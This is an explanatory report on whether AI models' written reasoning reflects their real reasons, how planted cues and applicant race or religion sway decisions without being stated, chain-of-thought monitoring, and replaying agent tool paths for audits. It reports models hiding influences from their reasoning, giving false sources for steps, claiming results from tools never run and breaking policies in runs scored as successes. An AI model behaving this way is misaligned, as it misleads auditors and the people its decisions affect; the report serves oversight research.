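Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with each cue. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning contained such a word, but only 28.6% of the answers did. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorted a slightly different set of 10,506 influenced cases. The cue appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of the cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

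The table lists the share of influenced cases in which the reasoning mentioned the cue, according to two grading methods. It also lists the share of these cases in which the keyword search found the cue in the reasoning but not in the answer.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as grader | Keywords plus three models as graders | In the reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
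| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
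| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful reasoning by the first measure, yet only 5.3% of its answers contained a cue-related word. A company that chose this model for its faithfulness and then logged only the answers would miss nearly all the evidence. A low figure in the last column can mean that the reasoning and the answer both mention the cue, as with Qwen3.5-27B, or that often neither does, as with Seed-1.6-Flash.

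Young interprets the gap as a sign that models recognize the cue and suppress it in the answer, but there are simpler explanations. The prompt asked for one option, not reasons, so a short answer may leave out the cue along with any other reasons. Also, the keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning about science. The direction of the gap is believable because it appeared in all twelve models, but its size is uncertain.

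### How far the rate depends on the grader

Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and Young reported 74.8%. Part of the difference may come from Young's more explicit cues or from changes to the model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases to find out how much the grading matters.

A list of 38 keyword patterns put the overall rate at 74.4%. When three language models then voted on the cases without a keyword match, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case itself, put it at 69.7%. The highest and lowest figures are 12.9 points apart, although the models' behavior was exactly the same. For two of the five cues, the professor's opinion and the supposed earlier choice, the gap was much wider:

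| Planted cue | Keywords plus three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Supposed earlier choice | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| False metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer taken without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's row shows how the grading methods differ. If the reasoning contains "the professor suggests C" and then argues for C from the facts of the question, a keyword match counts that as a mention. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor, and it could reasonably decide that the text presented the facts as the reason. In 883 cases the keyword method found a mention and Claude did not, and in two cases Claude found one and the keyword method did not.

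The choice of grader also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with one method and seventh with the other. *Lie to Me* nevertheless describes the rankings as stable across the two, which the table of models does not bear out. Young had no people label the cases, so there is no independent standard for deciding which grader is closer to the truth. One published breakdown also doesn't add up: the keyword-only rates for the five cues imply an overall rate of about 82%, well above the reported 74.4%. (The 12.9-point spread doesn't depend on that figure.)

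A vendor's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor also names the cues and the grader.

### Hiring and loan decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models make a business decision, choosing which job applicants to interview. They gave each model the same résumés with different names or other signs of race and gender, and included instructions against bias. In simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt also described a real company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female applicants.

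Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasoning of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the conditions where the decisions were biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. With Claude 4 Sonnet, they looked at 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and again found no mention. (Zero in 63 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.)

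The evidence that race affected the decisions comes from the imbalance across many résumés. A changed decision on one résumé doesn't prove that race was the reason, because any small edit to a prompt can change an answer. An auditor with only one applicant's file and a sensible-looking chain of thought couldn't see the imbalance.

When the prompt included one company's description, requiring the models to reason before deciding eliminated the racial gap of 6 to 9 points. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks added the top-10% instruction. Written reasoning may therefore make decisions fairer in some settings, even though it didn't reveal the bias that remained in others.

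Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unstated influences on a model's decisions. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model proposes factors that might matter, and others edit applications to add or remove each factor. The method reports a factor if the decisions shift significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

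Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its explanation for the rejection, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, but in its explanation for the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Religion wasn't a stated reason for either decision. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Conventional software that compares the ratio with a written limit would treat it the same way in both applications.

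Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 points, so the factor made no difference to most applicants. The edits may also have changed more than the intended factor, and some produced unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret biases. The method found 85% of them and correctly left out every bias that the reasoning stated.

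A chain of thought can mention a factor and still misstate its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic factors far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it often called them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so a chain of thought can pass their filter even when the factor it calls irrelevant did affect the decision. More generally, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) compared five models on eleven kinds of bias and found that bias in the reasoning correlated only loosely with bias in the output, at less than 0.6.

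### Comparing the text with the model's internal numbers

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for influences inside the network. Karvonen and Marks did this with open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. For each layer, they averaged the internal numbers over texts about one group and then over texts about the other. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *u* that tracks race or gender. They then edited every list of internal numbers *v* as the model read a résumé:

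*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, the edit moves every résumé's position to 3. After the edit, the gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The text of the résumés had not changed, so information about race and gender inside the network must have been influencing the decisions.

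This comes close to identifying an actual cause, but Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning only in commercial models and edited only open ones. They did not show both that race influenced the decision internally and that the reasoning left it out in the same model.

Li and colleagues compared written and internal evidence by giving a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model 200 pieces of code to check for security flaws. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal numbers whether the reasoning contained a step such as identifying a vulnerability. A classifier that saw only the text did about as well, so this result proved little. The researchers then removed the direction in those numbers linked to that step and ran the model again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step influenced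 the answer.

Before changing anything, Li and colleagues ran the model twice and got identical text in every case, so they could attribute the later changes to their edit and not to chance. Determinism makes experiments about a model's reasons easier to interpret, though it doesn't reveal those reasons by itself.

Young also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who found signs in models' internal numbers that the models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing. In those cases, the later steps may be sound arguments for the answer without having helped to produce it.

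A correct answer doesn't show that the logged chain of thought gives the model's actual reasons. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) used the model's probabilities to measure how much each step of a text depends on earlier steps. They divided the total dependence, *D*, into *D*₂, which the written logic accounts for, and *D*₁, which it doesn't, so *D*₁/*D* is the unfaithful share. This share was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was right, but it rose consistently with the model's uncertainty.

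### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

The main reply to these findings is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The paper argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text in some form. The text may leave out a simple influence, such as a professor's opinion, because the model can follow it without writing anything down.

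To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, together with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. The 131 clues ranged from trivial to complex. One was an email exchange about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, with a remark that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. To use this clue, a model had to work out 3 + 8 + 4 = 15.

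METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three plausibly contained neither a mention of the clue nor the steps for working it out.

That result uses a relaxed standard. METR gives an invented example in which a clue reads "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This meets the relaxed standard because the text includes every step, even though it gives a false source for them. Under a strict standard, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The relaxed standard makes sense for someone watching for a dangerous plan, but the false source would badly mislead an auditor who needs to know what a decision was based on.

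METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect that a model had used a clue, given the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue itself. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues, which the reasoning often did not mention.

These figures are impressive, but a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false where clue use is rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 376 others, so nearly four out of five alarms would be false. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

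A bigger problem is that METR's result is hard to apply to ordinary business decisions. When a model solves a very hard problem but its written reasoning contains no real solution, a reader can suspect that something is missing. A decision to reject an applicant rarely leaves such a gap, because almost any résumé offers several respectable reasons for rejection. Karvonen and Marks similarly say that reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs the steps to reach its answer, whereas in résumé screening it can produce a plausible justification afterward. METR's argument therefore supports reading the reasoning behind a long tax calculation more than the reasoning behind a yes-or-no judgment.

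Researchers now distinguish faithfulness from "monitorability", which is whether a reader can detect a particular behavior from the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work, including that the model needs the text for complex reasoning, and proposes what developers should disclose about them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which planted cues were harder to detect when they mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. It also cites an evaluation in which how useful the reasoning text was for predicting correctness depended heavily on the reader's capability and access to the prompt.

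Even a capable reader with all the relevant information can misjudge a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to grade security analyses, giving them the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On analyses by the DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, the graders' majority verdict was right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case the graders accepted a claim that hidden null characters could make a program write past the end of its memory. Whether or not that reasoning was faithful, it was wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

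### Using reasoning text as evidence

A logged chain of thought is good evidence of what the model wrote, and that alone can expose a fault. If the shop's log contains "Ordered February 27. That is 32 days", an auditor can see that the text counts from the order date, which is the wrong date under the policy, whatever else influenced the denial. If a loan system's logged reasoning cites the applicant's religion, the bank has reason to investigate.

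A factor's absence from the logged reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. If the reasoning never mentions race, pressure from a customer or an odd phrase in the prompt, these may still have affected the output. A company should not certify that a model ignored a factor just because the log doesn't mention it. Legal rights to an explanation and records of an agent's tool calls raise separate questions, but neither makes the model's own account proof of its reasons.

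The log should also label each text as full reasoning, a provider's summary, or a sentence from the answer. These are easy to confuse when stored in the same database column, and an auditor who mistakes a summary for the full reasoning will read too much into what it leaves out. The log should include the complete prompt with the reasoning, because a reader who can't see a planted or accidental cue is less likely to notice that the reasoning omits it.

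To find out whether a factor affects the assistant's decisions, the shop has to change that factor and compare the results. It could take several hundred past requests, remove the order date from each and count how many decisions change. It should also make an unimportant edit of similar size, such as removing the order number, because any edit will change some decisions. If removing the order date changes 60 decisions and removing the order number changes 10, the date probably influences the assistant, whether or not the assistant's reasoning mentions it.

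## When an agent repeats its decision but not its steps

So far the shop's assistant has only written replies. Suppose the shop also lets it look up orders, check delivery dates and send refunds through the payment system. The assistant is then an agent, and two runs that both end in "approved" can take different steps. It might check the delivery date before sending the refund on one run and skip the check on the next.

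An agent's behavior can vary more than a chatbot's because tool results become part of its prompt. If the agent searches for "kettle" on one run and "electric kettle" on another, it may retrieve different orders and then take different steps.

### What a replay can compare

A replay runs a case again under stated conditions and compares the result with the retained record. An agent's record should include its tool path, the ordered list of its tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes five levels of comparison, shown here with differences the refund agent might produce.

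| Level | What has to match | A difference it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | One run approves and another denies |
| Tool set | Which tools the agent called | Only one run checks the delivery date |
| Tool order | The tools, their order and any repeats | One run calls the payment system twice |
| Inputs | Tool order, plus what the agent sent to each tool | One run looks up a different customer's order |
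| Results | Inputs, plus what each tool returned | The same lookup returns a different delivery date |

Two runs that call the same tools in the same order always use the same set of tools, but runs that use the same set can call them in different orders. Neither kind of match guarantees the same decision, because the model writes its decision after the last tool result comes back. Runs can also reach the same decision through different tool calls.

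Researchers also have to turn these matches into a score. One score, case unanimity, is the share of cases on which every run agrees. Another finds the most common result for each case and calculates

agreement = (runs with the most common result) / (all runs of that case)

and then averages over the cases. If three runs produce two identical paths and one different path, the case is not unanimous, but its agreement is two thirds.

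### The same decision by different routes

Khatchadourian, who co-wrote the earlier IBM study that cleared models for regulated tasks based only on repeatability, applied these comparisons to 2,957 recorded runs on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent reviews a transaction alert and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. Its tools check sanctions lists, fetch customer profiles and calculate risk scores. In the other, the agent handles a faulty data record and decides whether to fix it, escalate it or quarantine it. Each task has 50 cases. Local models ran each case eight times, and hosted models ran it three times.

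The table gives case unanimity for five of the study's twelve combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Tool set | Tool order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data records | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3.3, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

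On data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision every time in 42 of the 50 cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 13. GPT-OSS 20B shows the reverse pattern. On three alerts it called the same tools in the same order on all eight runs, yet its recorded decision changed. (The logs did not consistently keep the inputs, so the agent may have asked those tools different questions.)

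Granite's scores were perfect because it ran as a text-only baseline and called no tools in any of its 400 runs, so the comparison was between empty lists of tool calls. Qwen got the same scores while using the tools. A buyer who saw only the percentages could not tell which model had checked the sanctions lists.

In case DQ-001, a data record contains a negative trade price. Claude Sonnet 4's recorded decision was "quarantine" on all three runs. On the first run, the agent looked up the exception, consulted earlier fixes twice, queried reference data and called the tool that escalates a case to a person. On the other two, it consulted earlier fixes three times and did not call the escalation tool. A bank would care whether the agent tried to alert someone.

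The 84% figure for decisions is less reliable than the 26% figure for tool order. When the software could not find a decision in an agent's answer about a data record, it entered "quarantine" by default, and the logs don't mark when this happened. A later paper, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" on 49 of the 50 data records. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the default, or from an agent that quarantines nearly everything. The logs also list a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests omitted that setting, so the models ran at their provider's default temperature.

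### Why three runs can look unanimous

Suppose an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and each run is independent. The probability that *k* runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The agent is equally variable in both tests, but the shorter one gives it fewer chances to show it. An engineer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing both decisions would need 29 runs of the case. Claude Sonnet 4's scores over three runs would probably have been lower over eight, so the table flatters it in comparison with the local models.

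The choice of score matters as much as the number of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the data records, *DFAH-Bench* reports 26% unanimity in tool order but 67.3% average agreement. Both figures can describe the same 150 runs, so a vendor could truthfully quote either. If 13 of the 50 cases were unanimous, 25 had two matching paths out of three, and 12 had three different paths, unanimity would be 13/50, or 26%, and average agreement would be (13 + 25 × 2/3 + 12 × 1/3)/50, or 67.3%.

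### Recording the inputs as well

*DFAH-Bench* first appeared in July 2026, and Khatchadourian has since revised it and added experiments. In its main replay test, on July 23, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran the alerts and data records three times. This time the software kept every call's inputs and results and did not fill in missing decisions. The table gives average agreement.

| Model | Decision | Tool order | Full tool path |
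|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, when all three paths differ, so 45% is closer to the minimum than it looks. Even when all three decisions matched, the full path varied in about two thirds of cases for each model. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so comparing their results revealed no further differences. It might reveal some with live tools, because data such as an account balance can change between runs.

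Both models ran without a temperature setting, so these figures don't show how either would behave under greedy decoding. Khatchadourian excluded 10 of the 200 model-case pairs because one of the three runs lacked a usable record. That left Claude Sonnet 5 with 44 data records, one short of the planned minimum.

On every run of case DQ-003, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the exception details, reference data and earlier fixes, in that order, and then escalated to a person. The runs therefore agree perfectly on both the decision and the order of tool calls. But the agent's searches of the earlier fixes used slightly different text. On the first run, the text ended in a reference to corporate actions, and the search found nothing. On the second and third, it ended in "lookup", and the search returned a record of 50 earlier cases that staff had resolved by escalating. The agent had seen a precedent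 before it decided on only those two runs.

The agent also worded its reason for escalating differently on each run, so the full paths all differ and agreement drops to one third. Ignoring the wording could raise agreement to two thirds at most, because the first run still used a different search. An exact comparison treats both differences alike. A reviewer would probably care much more about the missing precedent, though even that doesn't show that the first decision was wrong.

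As with reworded questions, averages can hide changes that cancel out. An older model, Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged 99.625% agreement on both decisions and tool order, but the two did not always change together. On case DQ-011, all eight recorded decisions were to fix the data automatically, but on one run the agent validated the fix and made no call to apply it. On case DQ-040, one recorded decision differed even though the tool order was the same on every run.

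Agents repeat their steps much more consistently when the task leaves them little choice. In another of Khatchadourian's tests, two small local models had to call the same four tools on every case to reconcile two sets of records. In all 99 groups of eight runs with usable records, every run had the same decision, final text and full tool path.

More recent models can also be very consistent in their outcomes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks, and almost every task got the same score each time. The average number of action batches per task also hardly changed between runs, though the actions themselves may have differed.

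Khatchadourian alone wrote both financial papers, which share some source records, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The cases are synthetic, and no outside expert has judged whether the changed paths were financially important. The detailed records behind the July test, including case DQ-003, are not public.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) offers some independent support for the pattern. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sequences of tools averaged 0.87 and the tool inputs averaged 0.69. The final replies had identical text less than 5% of the time. These runs used a temperature of 1, and none of the models is recent.

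### Matching records can have the same gap

All these scores depend on complete records. In September 2026, Khatchadourian tested such scores on incomplete ones. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, ran eight arithmetic cases three times each, for 48 runs. Their decisions and full tool paths matched on every case. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from every record and, in a separate version, deleted all the calls. Agreement was still perfect in both versions.

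This result follows more from logic than from anything about the models, since identical lists stay identical if each loses the same entry. A hundred matching logs can therefore all be missing the same call. For example, if the shop's software never records calls to the payment system, every log of a refund will omit the payment. The result doesn't show how often real logging software drops calls.

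A check of each record's format missed all the deletions, because an empty list is still a valid list. A check for required tools caught half of them, since half the runs were on cases that the agent could solve without tools. Khatchadourian caught all 48 deletions in each version by comparing the log with a second record, which the software made as each tool finished. Both records came from the same program, however, so the comparison would miss a fault that affected both. A shop could get better evidence by comparing the agent's log with the payment provider's own records.

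A record can also include a call without enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how many actions appear in the record from how much of each action an auditor can recover. A log that lists a database query but omits the search terms and the returned data does not show what the agent learned. The paper also describes a log that contains a customer lookup and an email, but not the earlier email that a policy check blocked or the human approval of the rewritten one. From that log, an auditor could not tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the policy.

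Gaps in a log are hard to interpret even after somebody notices them. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a missing field can mean that the event never happened, that the recorder omitted it, or that an older version of the log stored it differently. Agents also sometimes report results from tools they never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. It happened largely because the test software accepted the final answer and never ran the tool when a model wrote a tool request and an answer together. So when a log has no tool calls but the answer quotes a delivery date, the date may be invented or the log may be incomplete.

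Even a complete tool path can miss changes inside the systems the agent uses. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed runs of an older GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, a simulated collection of phone and web apps. They reran the agent's recorded code without calling the model, so any differences had to come from the software around it. Printed outputs, database changes and test verdicts all matched in 42 of the 71 runs. The database changes and verdicts matched in 66, and the verdicts matched in 70. The remaining run was too slow to finish.

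Most of the gap between 42 and 66 came from harmless differences in text about when login tokens expired. The gap between 66 and 70 was more serious, because in those four runs the outputs and verdicts matched while the databases held different data. In another case, two replays matched on everything Liu and Lu had required. When Liu and Lu then made the same password-reset request in both, the responses were identical, but the databases stored different reset codes because the replays had different random-number states.

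### Repeated permission decisions that break the rules

A business can have a second model, or judge, approve or stop each action its agent proposes. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested two such judges on a simulated bank's rules. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash writes out its decision, while a service called Jev picks from a fixed set of options and attaches probabilities.

The test used 108 situations in groups of three. In each group, the evidence showed that an action was permitted in one situation, showed that it was forbidden in another, and was missing in the third. One group concerned a referral offer that ended on September 15, 2025. The right decision was to allow the referral if the clock tool returned September 13, block it if the tool returned September 17, and ask for a review if the time was unavailable. Each judge saw every situation three times.

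| Measure | DeepSeek | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement across repeats | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Usable decisions that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with a unanimous wrong decision | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed with evidence missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Allowed when forbidden | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Blocked when permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

A buyer who chose by repeatability would pick Jev, which was wrong nearly half the time. Some errors would do no harm. In many of DeepSeek's errors, it blocked an action when the rule called for a review, and both stop the action. Jev never allowed a forbidden action, although it stopped many permitted ones. Khatchadourian wrote the rules and derived the correct answers from them, without independent human review.

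A smaller test on one referral task suggests that an agent's reasoning can affect its judge's decisions. After the offer had expired, Jev allowed 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's reasons for the action, but only 1 of 20 without them. Removing the reasons also shortened the input, which may explain part of the difference.

Khatchadourian also tried the judges in full banking conversations. The main experiment had 270 runs for each of three setups. The agent completed 121 tasks with only simple structural checks, 81 with DeepSeek as judge, and 70 with Jev as judge. Across all the banking experiments, 47 of 1,080 runs had no usable outcome, which prevented the planned statistical tests. The missing runs in the main experiment could not have changed its ranking, whatever their outcomes. But the ranking doesn't show which setup was safest, because a judge can lower the completion rate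 by blocking bad actions as well as good ones. Many requests never reached a judge because they exceeded a size limit.

### When different paths are equally good

A changed path is not necessarily a fault. An agent that checks the sanctions list and then the customer profile does the same work as one that checks them in reverse order. *EnvFactory* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, allows for this by rewarding the right final state as well as a matching path. It notes that independent lookups can come in any order and that inputs such as a limit on the number of results can vary harmlessly. Claude Sonnet 4's changes in tool order on alerts may be similarly harmless. The model called the same set of tools on every run of all 50 cases, but a comparison of tool order would flag 28 of them.

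Yagubyan's results support this objection for tool inputs but not for the choice of tools. Combinations of model and task whose tool sequences were very similar across runs were correct 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the rest. Variation in the inputs had no statistically reliable link to correctness. Much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another for a search that ignored capital letters.

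Inputs can still greatly affect the answer. Gurram let agents choose their first tool call, then changed one input to a valid but wrong value before the tool ran, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The two findings are compatible because Yagubyan measured the variation that agents produce on their own, while Gurram deliberately picked changes that mattered. A score that only counts changed inputs gives a change in capitalization the same weight as a wrong city.

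Unstable paths may also just reflect a hard task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times each on 200 questions that required searching several documents. Answers were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where a model took at most two different paths, and 41% to 65% of the time where it took four or more. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistent paths and correct answers disappeared for Claude and weakened for the other three models. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of the questions had consistent paths but a wrong majority answer.

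In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) controlled for task difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The successful runs stayed closer to the tools that other models typically used when they succeeded, but only by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee concludes that departing from the usual tools causes failure. However, the difference was not detectable in the first half of the runs, so some agents may have turned to unusual tools because they were already failing.

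The objection is weakest where the rules cover the steps as well as the result. A refund that reaches the right customer without the required identity check still breaks the rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined customer-service runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that a public benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these runs, depending on the model and task area, involved a violation such as breaking a policy or telling the customer something false. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, so the exact shares are uncertain.

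The shop therefore has to decide which differences matter before it compares runs. The refund agent may read the policy before or after the order record, and it may word its reason for the refund in any way. It must check the delivery date before it pays and pay only once, and the order number and amount must match the customer's order. If two runs differ only in reading order or wording, nobody needs to investigate. A run in which the agent pays before checking the date needs attention even if a hundred other runs did the same.

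## What an audit needs and what an exact rerun supplies

Suppose the customer with the kettle complains, and the shop brings in an outside auditor. The engineers send the original request to the deterministic assistant again, with the same order record and the date still set to March 31, and get the same denial word for word. The auditor now knows that the assistant gives the same answer to the same input, but not whether the shop owed the customer a refund or who should have caught the mistake.

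### Seven questions about one decision

| What the auditor has to find out | Where the answer comes from | What an exact rerun adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which system and version ran? | The log: model version, prompt template, settings and server software | Nothing, because nobody can set up the rerun without knowing this |
| What was it given? | The log: the complete prompt, including the policy text, order record and date | Nothing, for the same reason |
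| What did it do? | The log, compared with an outside record such as the payment provider's | A check on the logged text |
| Which rule applied? | A human record: the refund policy in force on March 31 and who approved it | Nothing |
| Was the result right? | A person who applies the policy to the facts; a test set shows how often the assistant is right on similar requests | Nothing |
| Who was responsible? | A human record: who owned the assistant, who approved its use and who could overrule it | Nothing |
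| What would have changed the decision? | Reruns with one fact changed | The starting point for the comparison |

An auditor can fill in most of this table without running the model, as long as the shop kept good records and the log includes every tool call.

The log records which policy text the assistant received, but not whether that text was still the shop's policy. If the shop had extended the limit to 45 days on March 15 and nobody had updated the prompt, the assistant would have applied the wrong rule even though the log was accurate and the rerun was exact. The auditor would need a dated record of the policy change to discover the error.

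Anyone with the policy and a calendar can work out the right answer for the kettle, because March 31 is 28 days after delivery. Results on a test set can't show whether an individual decision was correct. If the assistant decides 98 of 100 similar requests correctly, the shop knows roughly what to expect from the next request, but this customer's denial could still be a mistake.

The software account that sent the denial may be in the log, but the manager who let denials go out without a person reading them won't be, unless somebody wrote that decision down.

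A log records only what happened, so it can't show what would have changed the decision. The assistant's reasoning may include a claim about this, such as "an order placed two days later would have qualified". But reasoning text can omit or misstate what influenced the decision, so the auditor should treat the claim as a prediction to test.

### Reproducing a fault and checking a repair

Repeatability is most useful to the person who has to find and fix a fault. If a sampled system wrongly denies a request on 2% of runs, an engineer will need 50 runs on average to see the denial, and 149 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a deterministic system wrongly denies the request, the first rerun will reproduce the denial.

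The engineer can also use the rerun to collect evidence that the live system did not keep, such as the probability of each token. These probabilities are the same ones that led to the customer's denial if the server repeats every calculation to the last bit, but they may differ slightly on an ordinary server.

Suppose the engineers then add a sentence to the prompt telling the assistant to count from the delivery date. With a deterministic assistant, one run shows whether the kettle request now succeeds. They can also rerun 500 old requests and read only those where the decision changed, because the new sentence must have caused every change. With sampled output, if each request has a 5% chance of getting a different decision on a rerun, about 25 decisions will change even if the new sentence has no effect.

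Sampling also makes it harder to show that the repair worked. The engineers would need 59 successful runs of the kettle request in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the assistant now fails on it less than 5% of the time. They would need 299 to lower that limit to 1%.

Engineers can rerun a case exactly without greedy decoding if the system records its sampling seed and its server uses batch-invariant routines.

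### Changing one fact

The auditor suspects the assistant denied the refund because of the order date. To test this, the engineers change the date from February 27 to March 1 in both the customer's message and the order record, and leave everything else alone. If a deterministic assistant denies the original request and approves the changed one, the edit changed the decision.

With sampled output, both versions might produce a mix of approvals and denials, so the auditor has to compare rates. The usual approximate formula for the number of runs per version is

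*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. For approval rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs per version and 770 in total.

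The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 runs per version, while a dozen or so are usually enough to tell 20% from 80%. For a short chat, 770 runs may cost very little. For an agent that takes 20 minutes per case, they take 257 hours, compared with 40 minutes for the deterministic pair. The gap in runs also widens as the auditor tests more facts. Changing seven facts, one at a time, takes eight runs on a deterministic system and 3,080 on the sampled one.

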